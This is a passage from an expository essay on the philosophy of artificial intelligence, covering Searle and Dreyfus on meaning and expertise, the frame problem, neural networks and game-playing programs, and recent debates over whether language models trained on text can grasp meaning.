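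Searle had already conceded that a stricter definition requiring real causal relations between a program's states could probably exclude the wall, but he thought an observer would still have to assign the symbols. He was partly right. If a circuit's output voltage is high only when both its inputs are high, what it computes depends on what "high" stands for. If "high" stands for 1, the circuit computes "and", since it gives 1 only for two 1s, but if "high" stands for 0, it computes "or", since it gives 0 only for two 0s. The observer's choice settles which name fits, but it does not change which voltages cause which. A functionalist can say that minds depend on those causal relations, not on the names.

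Searle's new claim also weakened his argument of 1984. If syntax is only a description that people apply to a machine, then the machine is not purely syntactic, and the question is whether physical causes organised in that way can produce meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses a toaster as an example. If a light square of bread counts as 0 and a dark one as 1, a toaster rewrites 0s as 1s, but nobody finds it puzzling that a device described this way can make toast.

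### Meaning and possible consciousness

Searle began his own account of meaning by distinguishing original from derived intentionality. A written sentence has derived intentionality, since it is about something only because people interpret it, whereas a thought has original intentionality and needs no interpreter. He thought computers could have only the derived kind. He came to hold that a state must be at least potentially conscious to have original intentionality. On this view, a sleeping woman can still believe that Paris is in France because the belief could become conscious when she wakes.

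If this is correct, no amount of internal organisation or contact with the world would give meaning to a machine that could not be conscious. Chalmers observed in 1996 that consciousness had become the real issue, although Searle had first directed his argument against machine intentionality. The original thought experiment gives little support to this change, because the man in the room is conscious throughout but does not know what the symbols stand for. Searle therefore needed a separate reason to think that only something capable of consciousness could have that knowledge.

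Dennett denied that there is any original intentionality to explain. We say that a chess program wants to protect its queen because this helps us predict its next move, and he thought we attribute beliefs to other people, and even to ourselves, for the same sort of reason. On his view, a machine whose behaviour we can predict in this way has the only kind of intentionality there is. This avoids having to find a special ingredient in brains, but someone who interprets a machine must already have thoughts about it, and it is hard to see how those thoughts could depend on being useful to an interpreter.

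A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia raises another difficulty for Searle. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you answer 12. But as you heard the question, you consciously experienced hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14, while the rest of your mind processed 5 and 7 correctly. Followers of Wittgenstein would say that you understood the question, because you used the words properly and the private experience played no part. If the experience determines what the question meant to you, then you misunderstood it, although the mistake made no difference to your answer.

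## Dreyfus on expertise, relevance and learning machines, 1980 to 2017

While Searle and his critics argued about meaning, Hubert Dreyfus continued to ask what machines could do. He had argued since 1965 that human skill does not consist in following rules. But Dreyfus (1992) admitted in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the third edition of his book, that he had lacked an argument against researchers who thought they could represent any skill in symbols. His brother Stuart, an engineering professor at Berkeley, supplied that argument by describing how people become skilled.

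### From novice to expert

The brothers first set out their model in a report for the US Air Force, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980), *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*. They developed it in a book, *Mind Over Machine* (1986), which renamed some of the stages. In the later version, a chess player progresses like this:

| Stage | What guides the player | Example |
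|---|---|---|
| Novice | Rules about features that anyone can identify | Adding up the value of each side's pieces |
| Advanced beginner | Aspects of a position that the player has learned to see | Noticing that the king's side is weak |
| Competent | A chosen goal, which determines what matters | Deciding to attack and looking for moves that help |
| Proficient | A sense of where the position is heading | Seeing within seconds that White must attack on the king's side |
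| Expert | An immediate sense of what to do | The right move comes to mind |

Beginners start with rules because they have nothing else to rely on. Stuart Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, explains that the teacher first breaks the task into features that a beginner can recognise. A novice driver, for example, changes gear at the speed the instructor named, while an expert who enters a wet bend too fast eases off the accelerator without deciding to.

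The model challenged expert systems, the most fashionable programs of the 1980s. Engineers built them by asking specialists how they made decisions and turning the answers into rules. If the brothers were right, the specialists would mostly recall the rules they had used as beginners, and the program would never be better than competent. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder of expert systems, thought that experts still follow their old rules unconsciously, as people do when they tie their shoelaces. Dreyfus replied that this was like saying that a cyclist who learned with training wheels now rides with invisible ones.

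Events partly supported the brothers. Researchers at Rockefeller and Cornell spent years on a program for diagnosing blood diseases, then gave up because experienced doctors could not explain how they recognised common patterns. In 1992 Japan closed its ten-year Fifth Generation project, which was meant to produce intelligent machines but had little effect on the computer market. But a Stanford program called DENDRAL worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory data about as well as specialists did. Dreyfus accepted this and attributed it to the narrowness of the task. So even if experts do not use rules, a program that does can sometimes match them.

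Critics also objected that the brothers had only described how expertise feels. They argued that an expert's brain may be applying rules the expert is unaware of, and that nobody had suggested what else it could be doing. The brothers first suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations, paired with responses that had worked. Dreyfus later conceded that this was vague and implausible. The brothers found a better answer in neural networks.

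### The frame problem and SHRDLU

According to the skill model, experts see at once what matters in a situation. A program that works from stored facts needs a procedure to determine this. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described part of this difficulty in 1969 and called it the frame problem.

Suppose a program uses logical statements to describe blocks on a table, and a robot arm moves the red block into a box. The program has a rule from which it can infer that the red block is now in the box. But the rule doesn't imply that the red block is still red, or that the blue block is where it was. The programmer can add a statement about each thing that an action leaves unchanged, but with ten kinds of action and a hundred facts this could take nearly a thousand statements. A shortcut is to have the program treat every fact as unchanged unless a rule changes it.

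The shortcut works well for blocks. In a kitchen, however, moving a tray also moves the cups on it, and may spill them or scald a child standing too close. Either the programmer has to anticipate all such effects or the program has to check each of its facts to see whether the move has changed it. Philosophers often use "frame problem" for this wider difficulty, which is a form of the relevance problem.

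In 1973 Marvin Minsky proposed storing knowledge in "frames", which describe typical situations, such as a child's birthday party, with default values for the details. Frames do not solve the frame problem. Before a program can use the birthday party frame, it must identify the situation as a birthday party, which requires picking out the relevant facts. Adding a frame for choosing frames would raise the same difficulty.

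SHRDLU, the blocks program that Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, avoided the problem because Winograd had decided in advance what could matter. Its abilities were still impressive. In a conversation that Dreyfus reprinted, a user told SHRDLU that he owned nothing that supported a pyramid, then asked whether he owned the box. The box had a blue pyramid in it, so SHRDLU correctly answered no.

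Herbert Simon, usually an opponent of Dreyfus, denied that SHRDLU understood owning. SHRDLU could check whether an object had the label "owned", but it could not remember buying the object, look for a receipt or respond differently when asked to move someone else's property. Dreyfus thought even these abilities would not be enough, because owning makes sense only to members of a community with customs about property. This requirement is much stronger, and one could object that a foreigner can understand a custom without taking part in it.

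Minsky and Seymour Papert had expected that researchers could describe such matters in small, separate theories. Their example was a girl called Janet who tells another child that his ball isn't very good and offers him her lollipop for it. To understand her, a program would need to know about bargaining, owning, eating, wanting, pretending and much else. They admitted that the list seemed endless at first, but predicted that adding to it would get harder and harder. Dreyfus saw no reason to believe this. In his view, one has to know the everyday world already to make sense of bargaining, so knowledge of that world can't be built up from separate pieces such as a theory of bargaining.

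### Cyc

Douglas Lenat agreed with Dreyfus that AI had stalled for lack of common sense, but he thought the remedy was to write that common sense down. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to record the knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it. An example of such knowledge is that when President George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is there too. Lenat gave the project a 60 percent chance of success.

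One of his examples shows why he thought so much knowledge was necessary: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Readers take "it" to be the dog. If the second sentence is "She smashed it" or "She pressed her nose up against it", they take "it" to be the window. Dreyfus argued that readers work this out by imagining themselves in Mary's place, which draws on their feelings and their experience of getting close to things behind a barrier, rather than by consulting facts about dogs and glass. Language models now handle such sentences without a body or a hand-written list of facts.

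Dreyfus's main objection was to how Cyc would retrieve relevant facts. To understand a sentence, it would have to classify the situation, search its millions of facts for any that might be relevant, and then determine which of them were. Each new fact would make the search longer, whereas people who know a lot about a friend find it easier to remember what matters about her. Lenat recognised the problem. He planned to let the program search inefficiently at first, then to identify the further knowledge people use to narrow their searches and add it. Dreyfus replied that this knowledge would just be more facts whose relevance the program would have to determine.

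This is the regress argument Dreyfus had used in the 1960s, and it has the same weakness. A library catalogue adds to the paper in a library, yet it makes books easier to find. Added knowledge can speed up a search or slow it down, depending on how the programmers organise it, so only experience with the system could show who was right.

Lenat's side pointed to Madeleine, a patient described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, but she had acquired common sense from books that other people read to her. Dreyfus replied that Madeleine also had feelings, a body that others moved around in the world, and long practice in talking to people. He was right that she was very unlike a computer, but her case shows that a person can acquire common sense without much of the bodily experience he had stressed, and he did not say how much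 was essential.

Dreyfus predicted that the attempt to build intelligence out of explicit facts would be over by the end of the century. Lenat's team instead kept adding to Cyc for decades, and some businesses used it, but it never became able to educate itself by reading, as Lenat had hoped it would.

### What the brothers granted to neural networks

In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus described the history of AI as a contest between researchers who wanted to represent the world in symbols and others who wanted to imitate the brain's ability to learn. Frank Rosenblatt led the second group in the 1950s with the perceptron, a simple network that learned to classify patterns. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published a book on what perceptrons cannot do, and most researchers abandoned networks.

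A small example shows the kind of limit they had in mind. A unit multiplies one input by a weight *a* and the other by a weight *b*, and switches on if the sum is greater than a threshold *t*. Each input is 0 or 1, and the unit should switch on only when exactly one of them is 1.

- With both inputs at 0 it must stay off, so *t* ≥ 0.
- With only one input at 1 it must switch on, so *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*.
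- It follows that *a* + *b* > 2*t* ≥ *t*, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are 1, which is wrong.

Changing the weights can't solve this problem, but adding a unit between the inputs and the output can, because that unit can detect when both inputs are 1 and suppress the output. The brothers accepted Minsky and Papert's mathematics, which concerned networks without such intermediate layers, but complained that the book gave readers the impression that networks with more layers were hopeless too.

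By the mid-1980s researchers could train networks with several layers. One of these, NETtalk, learned to read English aloud without being given rules of pronunciation. It received seven characters at a time and had to pronounce the middle one. At first it produced noise, but after many hours of training, native speakers could easily understand it. When researchers trained it from different starting points and examined its intermediate units, they found no set of features that appeared every time.

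The Dreyfus brothers concluded that neural networks escape the critique of rule-based AI, because that critique applied to programs that need a theory of their subject and a network seemed to manage without one. In support, they argued in 1988 that a single new correction could change what a network's units responded to, so the units had not found the real structure of the subject. By 1992 Hubert Dreyfus had realised that this argument assumed its own conclusion, because a network that had found the real structure would not have needed the correction.

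### Generalising as people do

The brothers thought the problem of common sense would return in a new form with neural networks. A useful network has to respond correctly to cases outside its training, which means treating them as the same type as cases it has met. But its training examples alone do not determine what counts as the same type. If someone asks how the sequence 2, 4, 8 continues, most people say 16, because each number is double the one before. The formula *n*² − *n* + 2 also gives 2, 4 and 8, and its next number is 14. A network that answered 14 would have generalised, but in a way that people find unnatural.

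Designers can prevent this by building a network that can learn only certain kinds of pattern. Dreyfus and Dreyfus objected that the good sense then belongs to the designer, and that the network will fail when a new context requires a pattern the designer ruled out. They suggested that a network might need the size and structure of a human brain to generalise as people do. To learn from its own experience, it would also require human needs and emotions, and a body that moves and can be hurt as ours can. Dreyfus later gave the example of mirror images, which look similar to us because of the kind of bodies we have.

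The Dreyfus brothers are right that something other than the examples has to favour one way of generalising from them over another, and this holds for people as much as for machines. In people it may well be the body and its needs, but the brothers did not show that nothing else would work. Perhaps a network trained on enough examples of human judgement could learn which similarities matter to people without sharing the reasons they matter.

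In 1992 Dreyfus illustrated the danger with a story about the army training a network to tell photographs of a forest with tanks in it from photographs without tanks. The network did well, even on photographs that the researchers had kept out of the training, but it failed on a new set taken in the same forest. Someone then noticed that in the original set, the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and the ones without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

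Dreyfus gave no source for the tank story, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation of it, concludes that it probably never happened. People tell the story in several incompatible versions. In some the network learned the time of day, and in others a difference in how the film was developed. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin later said that the story came from him. He recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks, and suggesting afterward that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. If his memory is right, the story began as an objection from the audience, not a failed army project. The story is not evidence for Dreyfus's point, but the point holds without it because networks do learn shortcuts of this kind.

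### Learning from rewards

Dreyfus also objected that when a network learns from labelled examples, the intelligence comes from the person who chooses and labels them, and that this person has to notice when circumstances change and retrain the network. He therefore had higher hopes for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from the results.

He explained it with a program that learns the shortest route across a city. For each intersection, the program stores an estimate of the distance still to go. Suppose it is at an intersection with two exits. One leads to an intersection 3 blocks away with an estimate of 5, and the other to an intersection 2 blocks away with an estimate of 7. The first route totals 8 blocks and the second 9, so the program learns to choose the first and changes the estimate for the current intersection to 8. After many trips the estimates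 become accurate, although the program never builds a map. Gerald Tesauro used the same idea for backgammon. His program played hundreds of thousands of games against itself and reached the level of a good tournament player.

Dreyfus thought this matched the way people acquire most skills, by trial and error and without a teacher. An expert, too, can often judge how good a situation is without being able to say why. But he saw two obstacles to going further.

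One was relevance. In his example, a baseball manager sends in a substitute batter, who wins the game. The owner complains that the computer showed a lower average for the substitute than for the man he replaced. The manager answers that the substitute does better in day games, and the owner replies that he does worse against left-handed pitchers. Statistics cannot settle the argument, because the two men disagree about which statistics to use. A program could try to learn which features matter by keeping records, but some features matter only in combination. Thirty yes-or-no features form 435 pairs, 4,060 groups of three and more than a billion groups altogether. Outside games, nobody can list all the features that might matter.

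The other obstacle was defining the reward. The rules of a game determine who has won, but in everyday life a programmer would have to write a rule that scores each action. People instead sense directly, from their needs and feelings, how well they are doing. Dreyfus called reinforcement learning a small step in the right direction, but thought substantial progress highly unlikely in the foreseeable future.

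### "Why Heideggerian AI Failed"

Some researchers had meanwhile tried to build machines along the lines Dreyfus's philosophy suggested. Heidegger had observed that a carpenter absorbed in hammering notices the hammer only if something is wrong with it, and does not otherwise think of it as an object with a weight and a shape. In a 2007 paper, "Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian", Dreyfus assessed three attempts to apply such ideas.

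Rodney Brooks at MIT built insect-like robots that had no internal map and responded directly to their sensors. Dreyfus approved, because a robot that checks its sensors again instead of relying on a stored description has no description to keep up to date, and so avoids the frame problem. But each robot responded only to a fixed set of features that its designers had chosen, and could not learn that something new had become important.

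Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game. It represented things by their role in what the player was doing. Chapman's example of such a representation was "the cup I am drinking from", which refers to different cups at different times. Dreyfus thought this came closer to Heidegger's account of the hammer than any earlier program had. But he objected, as he already had in 1992, that the programmers had decided beforehand which roles there were and when each was relevant.

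The philosopher Michael Wheeler proposed a cognitive science in which thinking depends on the body and its surroundings, and the mind uses only temporary representations tied to the task at hand. Dreyfus welcomed the emphasis on the body but thought Wheeler had kept too much of traditional cognitive science. Dreyfus held that skilled action at its best uses no representations and depends on a general familiarity with the world that is not a way of solving problems.

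To explain how a brain could work like this, Dreyfus turned to Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist at Berkeley. Freeman recorded electrical activity across the part of a rabbit's brain that first processes smells. Once a rabbit had learned that a smell mattered, for instance because it came with food or water, sniffing it made the whole region settle into a characteristic pattern. Freeman described such a pattern as an attractor, a state that a system falls into from many starting points, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere on its side. The pattern changed if the smell came to mean something different to the rabbit. When the rabbit learned a new smell, the patterns for the old ones shifted too.

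Dreyfus inferred that the rabbit's brain registers a smell's significance for the animal from the start, rather than identifying the smell and then looking up whether it is important. He also inferred that past learning has changed the whole system, so there is no list of facts to search and the relevance problem would not arise. Freeman had simulated his model on a computer, so Dreyfus was not claiming that the process was beyond computers. He argued that an artificial mind of this kind would find things significant in the way we do only if it had our needs, body and upbringing, and he saw little prospect of anyone modelling all that.

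Freeman's recordings are evidence about how rabbits perceive odors. Using them to explain how people follow a conversation requires much extrapolation, and Dreyfus wrote that time would tell whether Freeman was on the right track.

### Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaZero

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. The computer could examine about 200 million positions a second. Its victory refuted what Dreyfus had predicted about chess computers but not his account of human players, since Kasparov was not examining millions of positions.

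Martin and Williams describe how Deep Blue used its store of 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position on the board also occurred in those games, the machine looked up which moves the grandmasters had made, how often they had made them, how strong the players were and who had won. It then gave a bonus to the moves with the best record, and sometimes played one without any search. Deep Blue thus drew on grandmasters' moves without any of them having to explain their choices, whereas Dreyfus had assumed that a program could benefit from an expert's judgement only if the expert put it into rules.

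In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program by the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best go players, four games to one. Go has far more possible moves than chess, and Dreyfus had listed both among the games that computers could play only to a limited extent. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning, and it searched only the most promising lines of play. The first network learned from human games, and AlphaGo then improved by playing against itself.

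This result bears more directly on Dreyfus's claims about intuition than Deep Blue's does. AlphaGo's networks did something very like "zeroing in", which he had thought beyond the programs of 1965. They had learned to do it from a great many cases rather than from rules of thumb, as experts do in Dreyfus's skill model. In the second game AlphaGo made a move that it estimated a human player would choose about once in ten thousand times. Commentators at first took the move for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. Dreyfus had written in 1992 that people would call a machine stupid if it did not generalise as they do, but this move showed that, at least in go, a judgement unlike a human's can be a good one.

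Dreyfus died in April 2017. That December, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which learned chess, go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, by playing against itself. In a hundred games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, it won 28 and drew the rest, while examining about a thousandth as many positions a second. AlphaZero learned from no human games, so its judgement cannot have come from people who chose its examples, which is where Dreyfus had said earlier networks got theirs. It also had no body, needs or culture, so none of these is necessary for learning what matters in a chess position.

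The relevance problem is much easier in chess than elsewhere, however. The rules define every legal move and what counts as a win, regardless of how anyone feels, and everything that can affect the result is on the board. Dreyfus set games aside for this reason when he raised his objection about rewards in 1992. His example of an everyday skill was giving presents, where returning the same gift at once can be an insult and a tactful person may invent an occasion that nobody has thought of before. AlphaZero's method needs a rule for determining when the player has won, and nobody has written such a rule for giving presents.

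## Whether text alone can teach meaning, 2020 to 2026

Language models learned from an enormous amount of text, in which people describe nearly everything that matters to them, rather than from the rules of a game, as AlphaZero did. By 2019 models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 were doing well on tests of reading and reasoning, and some researchers wrote that the models understood language. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller replied that the models could not have learned what any word means from text alone.

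### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a text file. They define meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language, written *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*. Each pair in *M* matches an expression in *E* with a communicative intent in *I*, which is what someone uses the expression to get across. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with a speaker's wish to have a certain window opened. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. A language model's training text contains only expressions, which Bender and Koller argue is too little information for learning the pairs.

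In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus does not know what coconuts or ropes are. It may notice that these words appear in the same kinds of messages as "mango" and "nail", and that B used to answer such messages with "Cool idea, great job!" If it replies the same way, A may accept the answer, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus would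 fail here. When they tried a similar plea on GPT-2, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

Searle assumed that his room's answers were perfect, whereas Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". This makes their argument easier to check, but their examples have become less convincing. The octopus cannot give useful advice about bears because the cable carried only one pair's chat. Today's models are also trained on survival guides and give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller thought that more text would not help, since people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a learner does not have to memorise replies. Even a small table of word counts can produce sentences that are not in its training text.

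Two of their other examples do not depend on a shortage of text. Suppose a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub but never sees what any program does when it runs. Asking the model to run a program seems unfair, and Bender and Koller say that this is the point, because anyone who knows what a program means can run it. Or suppose a model trains on English text and, separately, on photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and someone then asks it how many dogs are jumping in a photograph. In both cases, nothing in the training data links the form to anything else.

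Bender and Koller conceded that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with information about what it means. Code on GitHub, for example, often includes unit tests, which specify what a program should output for a given input. They accepted that a learner designed to use these tests could learn something about what Java means.

They also answered the claim that children learn language just by hearing it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German, and toddlers learned a new word from a speaker who was attending to the same object, but not from one behind a screen. This is good evidence about children, but it does not rule out that a learner that reads far more text than anyone could in a lifetime could learn meaning in a different way.

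### The stochastic parrot

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mainly about the harm that ever larger language models might do through their environmental impact and the prejudices they absorb from web text. It is best known for describing a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning".

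Most of this definition is about how a model produces text. A model does use probabilities, but "stitching together sequences" describes a table of word counts better than a neural network, and "haphazardly" does not suit a model trained further to give answers that pass a test. Bender, Gebru and colleagues also denied that a model's text reflects "any model of the world", on the grounds that its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That does not follow, because a network might come to model the world if doing so helps it predict what people write. Researchers can look inside a network to see whether it has.

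The claim that a language model works "without any reference to meaning" is of a different kind, because if Searle was right, it could be true even of a network with a detailed internal model of the world. Besides the 2020 argument, the paper cites tests on which models had exploited accidental cues. On one test of reasoning about arguments, BERT's score fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the questions, so that particular words no longer gave away the answer. This showed that BERT had been taking a shortcut, but not whether words could mean something to a model that took no shortcuts.

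The paper also explains that people find meaning in a model's output because they automatically imagine an author with beliefs and intentions. But nobody is accountable for what a language model's text says. Fluent software can mislead even when a person wrote the original, as when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation program turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

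Both papers are about models from 2018 to 2020 trained only on text, but Bender still defends their conclusion. In a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) repeated that the octopus learns only patterns in form. She now puts more emphasis on interaction between people. In one of her examples, A wonders whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. B says yes. A concludes that B thinks A should take it, and B answers, "I didn't say that." Knowing the conventional meaning of "yes" is only the first step in working out what B is committed to. In an article a month earlier, Bender also rejected the term "artificial intelligence" as a marketing label for unrelated technologies.

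Some defenders of language models point out that blind and deafblind people acquire rich concepts without the usual senses. Bender objects that nobody has shown models to be like people, and that the comparison demeans blind and deafblind people. These cases show that understanding does not depend on any particular sense, but not that a learner could do without all of them, since a deafblind person can still touch things and lives among other people.

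### Counting coconuts and mangoes

The octopus noticed that certain words occur in similar messages. Linguists have long suspected that such words tend to have similar meanings, an idea called the distributional hypothesis, which Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, traces to a 1954 paper by Zellig Harris. Suppose the octopus counts how often four words occur near "eat", "tree" and "build":

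| | eat | tree | build |
|---|---|---|---|
| coconut | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| mango | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| rope | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| nail | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Each row is a vector. Cosine similarity compares two vectors by multiplying them entry by entry, adding the results and dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For "coconut" it is √(4² + 3² + 0²) = 5, and the other three rows also have length 5.

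- "coconut" and "mango": (4×3 + 3×4 + 0×0) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- "coconut" and "rope": (4×0 + 3×3 + 0×4) / (5×5) = 9/25 = 0.36

With counts like these, a score of 1 means two words occur in the same contexts in the same proportions, and 0 means they share none. The octopus can therefore work out that coconuts have more in common with mangoes than with ropes, although it has never seen any of them.

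A language model learns its vectors by predicting text instead of counting, and it uses far more than three numbers per word. The resulting structure can resemble things the model has no direct access to. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 study which found that text-only models arrange colour words much as human vision arranges colours. The people who wrote the text could see, and what they saw affected which words they used together.

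### Relabelling every word

Suppose that English speakers had always called coconuts "ropes" and ropes "coconuts". The numbers in the table would stay the same, but the first and third rows would swap labels. The word for coconuts would still have a similarity of 0.96 to the word for mangoes. The numbers would also stay the same if people replaced every word with an invented one. The structure does not depend on the labels, so it cannot by itself show which things the words stand for.

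Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, imagine English*, a language with the same words and grammar as English but a wildly different interpretation. If English* texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would learn the same weights and give the same outputs, so nothing inside the model would show which language it had learned.

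Such a language is possible if its changes in meaning fit together. People who used "coconut" for ropes would not write about eating coconuts unless "eat" also meant something else. But the changes would fit together in a world that was the mirror image of ours, where people used "left" for the side we call right. Most of them would write with the hand they call the right one, and their hearts would be on the side they call left. Their books would match ours word for word, so a reader who had only the books could not tell which world they came from.

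Few subjects are as symmetrical as left and right, and a rich structure of words may match the world well in only one way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye mention an argument by the computer scientist Anders Søgaard that the vectors of language models have nearly the same shape across languages, and nearly the same shape as the spaces of perception and physics. If so, someone with a model's vectors for colour words and a chart of colours might be able to match them without being told what any word meant. Bender and Koller had discussed a similar case, in which programs learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without example translations. They admitted that very accurate programs of this kind would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless translation did not require understanding.

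However, a learner can match two structures only if it has both, and the octopus has only one. The relabelling argument therefore refutes the claim that structure alone fixes what words refer to. It leaves open how much else a learner needs, which might be very little.

### Teaching GPT-3 where north is

In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested how well GPT-3, which had learned only from text, could generalise from a few examples. They showed it small grids, written out as text, with the direction words that applied to them, and then asked it about new grids. They ran a similar test with colour words, giving each colour as three numbers for its amounts of red, green and blue. Van Duijn and colleagues report that GPT-3 could extend the direction words to cases the examples had not covered.

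GPT-3 might have remembered similar grids from its training, so Patel and Pavlick also tested it in rotated worlds. If the examples put north at the right-hand edge of the grid and east at the bottom, someone who knows how the four directions are related will put south on the left and west at the top. GPT-3 could still generalise in rotated worlds, but not when the researchers scrambled the direction words so that no rotation would make sense of them. A scrambled world is no less familiar than a rotated one, but it lacks the relations between directions that a model can learn from text. The best explanation is that GPT-3 had learned these relations and needed only a few examples to attach the words to a grid.

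The ordinary colour test is weaker evidence, because web pages often list colour names beside their number codes. An advocate of the octopus argument could also point out that a grid written in characters is still text, so GPT-3 had connected words only to other symbols. But if a few examples are enough to connect "north" to a pattern of characters, they may also be enough to connect it to the numbers from a camera.

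### Meaning from relations between words

Researchers remain divided over whether text alone can teach meaning. In a 2022 survey cited by van Duijn and colleagues, about half of the language researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard 2025) distinguishes five standard positions. They differ partly over whether a model can have *inferential* meaning, which lies in how statements bear on one another, and whether it can also have *referential* meaning, which connects words to things.

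Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models can have the kind of meaning described by conceptual role theories, in which meaning comes from links between concepts. *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers* (2025) gives the example of a postage stamp, which is a stamp because of its connections to payment, letters and delivery. A lookalike that played no part in paying for post would not be a stamp. Many words, such as "justice", do not name anything one could point to, and almost nobody has learned the word "quark" by observing one. Text is full of the relations that give such words their meaning.

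The relabelling argument counts against this theory for words like "left". Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the theory fails even for "and", which seems to be its easiest case. A model may always infer "A and B" from A and B separately, and each of them from "A and B". But an electronic circuit that switches on only when both inputs are on has the same pattern, and it is not saying anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the pattern amounts to the meaning of "and" only if A and B already mean something.

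Piantadosi and Hill could reply that a word in a language model is related to thousands of others, not just to two inputs, so few other interpretations would fit. This is a good reply for "prime number", which is defined by its place in arithmetic. It is less convincing for "coconut", because someone who knew everything written about coconuts but could not recognise one would lack part of what most people mean by knowing the word.

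### Reference borrowed from other speakers

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a speaker does not need to be able to recognise a thing to refer to it. In an example adapted from theirs, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, because Gödel proved it. Her word therefore refers to Peano, although she could not pick him out and her only belief about him is wrong. It refers to him because she got the name from people who used it for him. A model's training text also consists of words that people used for particular things, so Mandelkern and Linzen think the model's "Peano" can refer to Peano too.

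This is a strong answer to the relabelling argument. If "Peano" had been the name of another mathematician, the same website could have left Lucy's brain in exactly the same state, and she would have been talking about the other man. A model would have the same weights after training on English*, but this does not show that its words refer to nothing, because what they refer to could depend on who wrote the text.

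A name's history does not always determine what the name refers to. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would no longer be talking about the emperor. To borrow a name, he thought, a speaker must intend to use it as the previous speaker did. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any such intention must be very slight, since many speakers could not describe it, and they know of no clear argument that a model could or could not have it. A model that keeps using "Napoleon" for the emperor, and switches to the aardvark when a user asks it to, at least behaves as if it had this kind of intention.

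### Grounding through feedback

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière look for the link to the world in a model's training instead of in its linguistic community. They rely on a historical theory of meaning, so they ask what function training has given a model's internal states. Learning to predict text may give those states only the function of predicting text. Human feedback adds factual accuracy as a standard. If a model writes that Paris is in Spain, raters will mark the answer down because Paris is in France, so training favours internal states that track where Paris is.

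However, training on human ratings equally favours states that track where the raters *think* Paris is. If the raters share a mistake, training rewards it. On this theory, the model's states might be about what people approve of rather than about cities. This objection applies less to tasks that a program checks, because whether code crashes does not depend on anyone's opinion. Such tasks also supply what Bender and Koller said was missing when a model learns from Java code alone. The case for grounding through training is therefore stronger for words about computer programs than for words about cities.

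Schüle doubts that feedback makes much difference to meaning, because it mainly controls the output and leaves the internal representations largely unchanged. Earlier GPT models had similar abilities with word meanings before developers began to use feedback. Mollo and Millière could answer that a thing can gain a function without changing, as a stone becomes a doorstop when someone starts keeping it to hold the door. But that person keeps the stone because it holds the door, so Mollo and Millière would need to show that training similarly preserves a model's representations because of what those representations track in the world.

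### No meaning without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject all these accounts. They argue that words have meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions.

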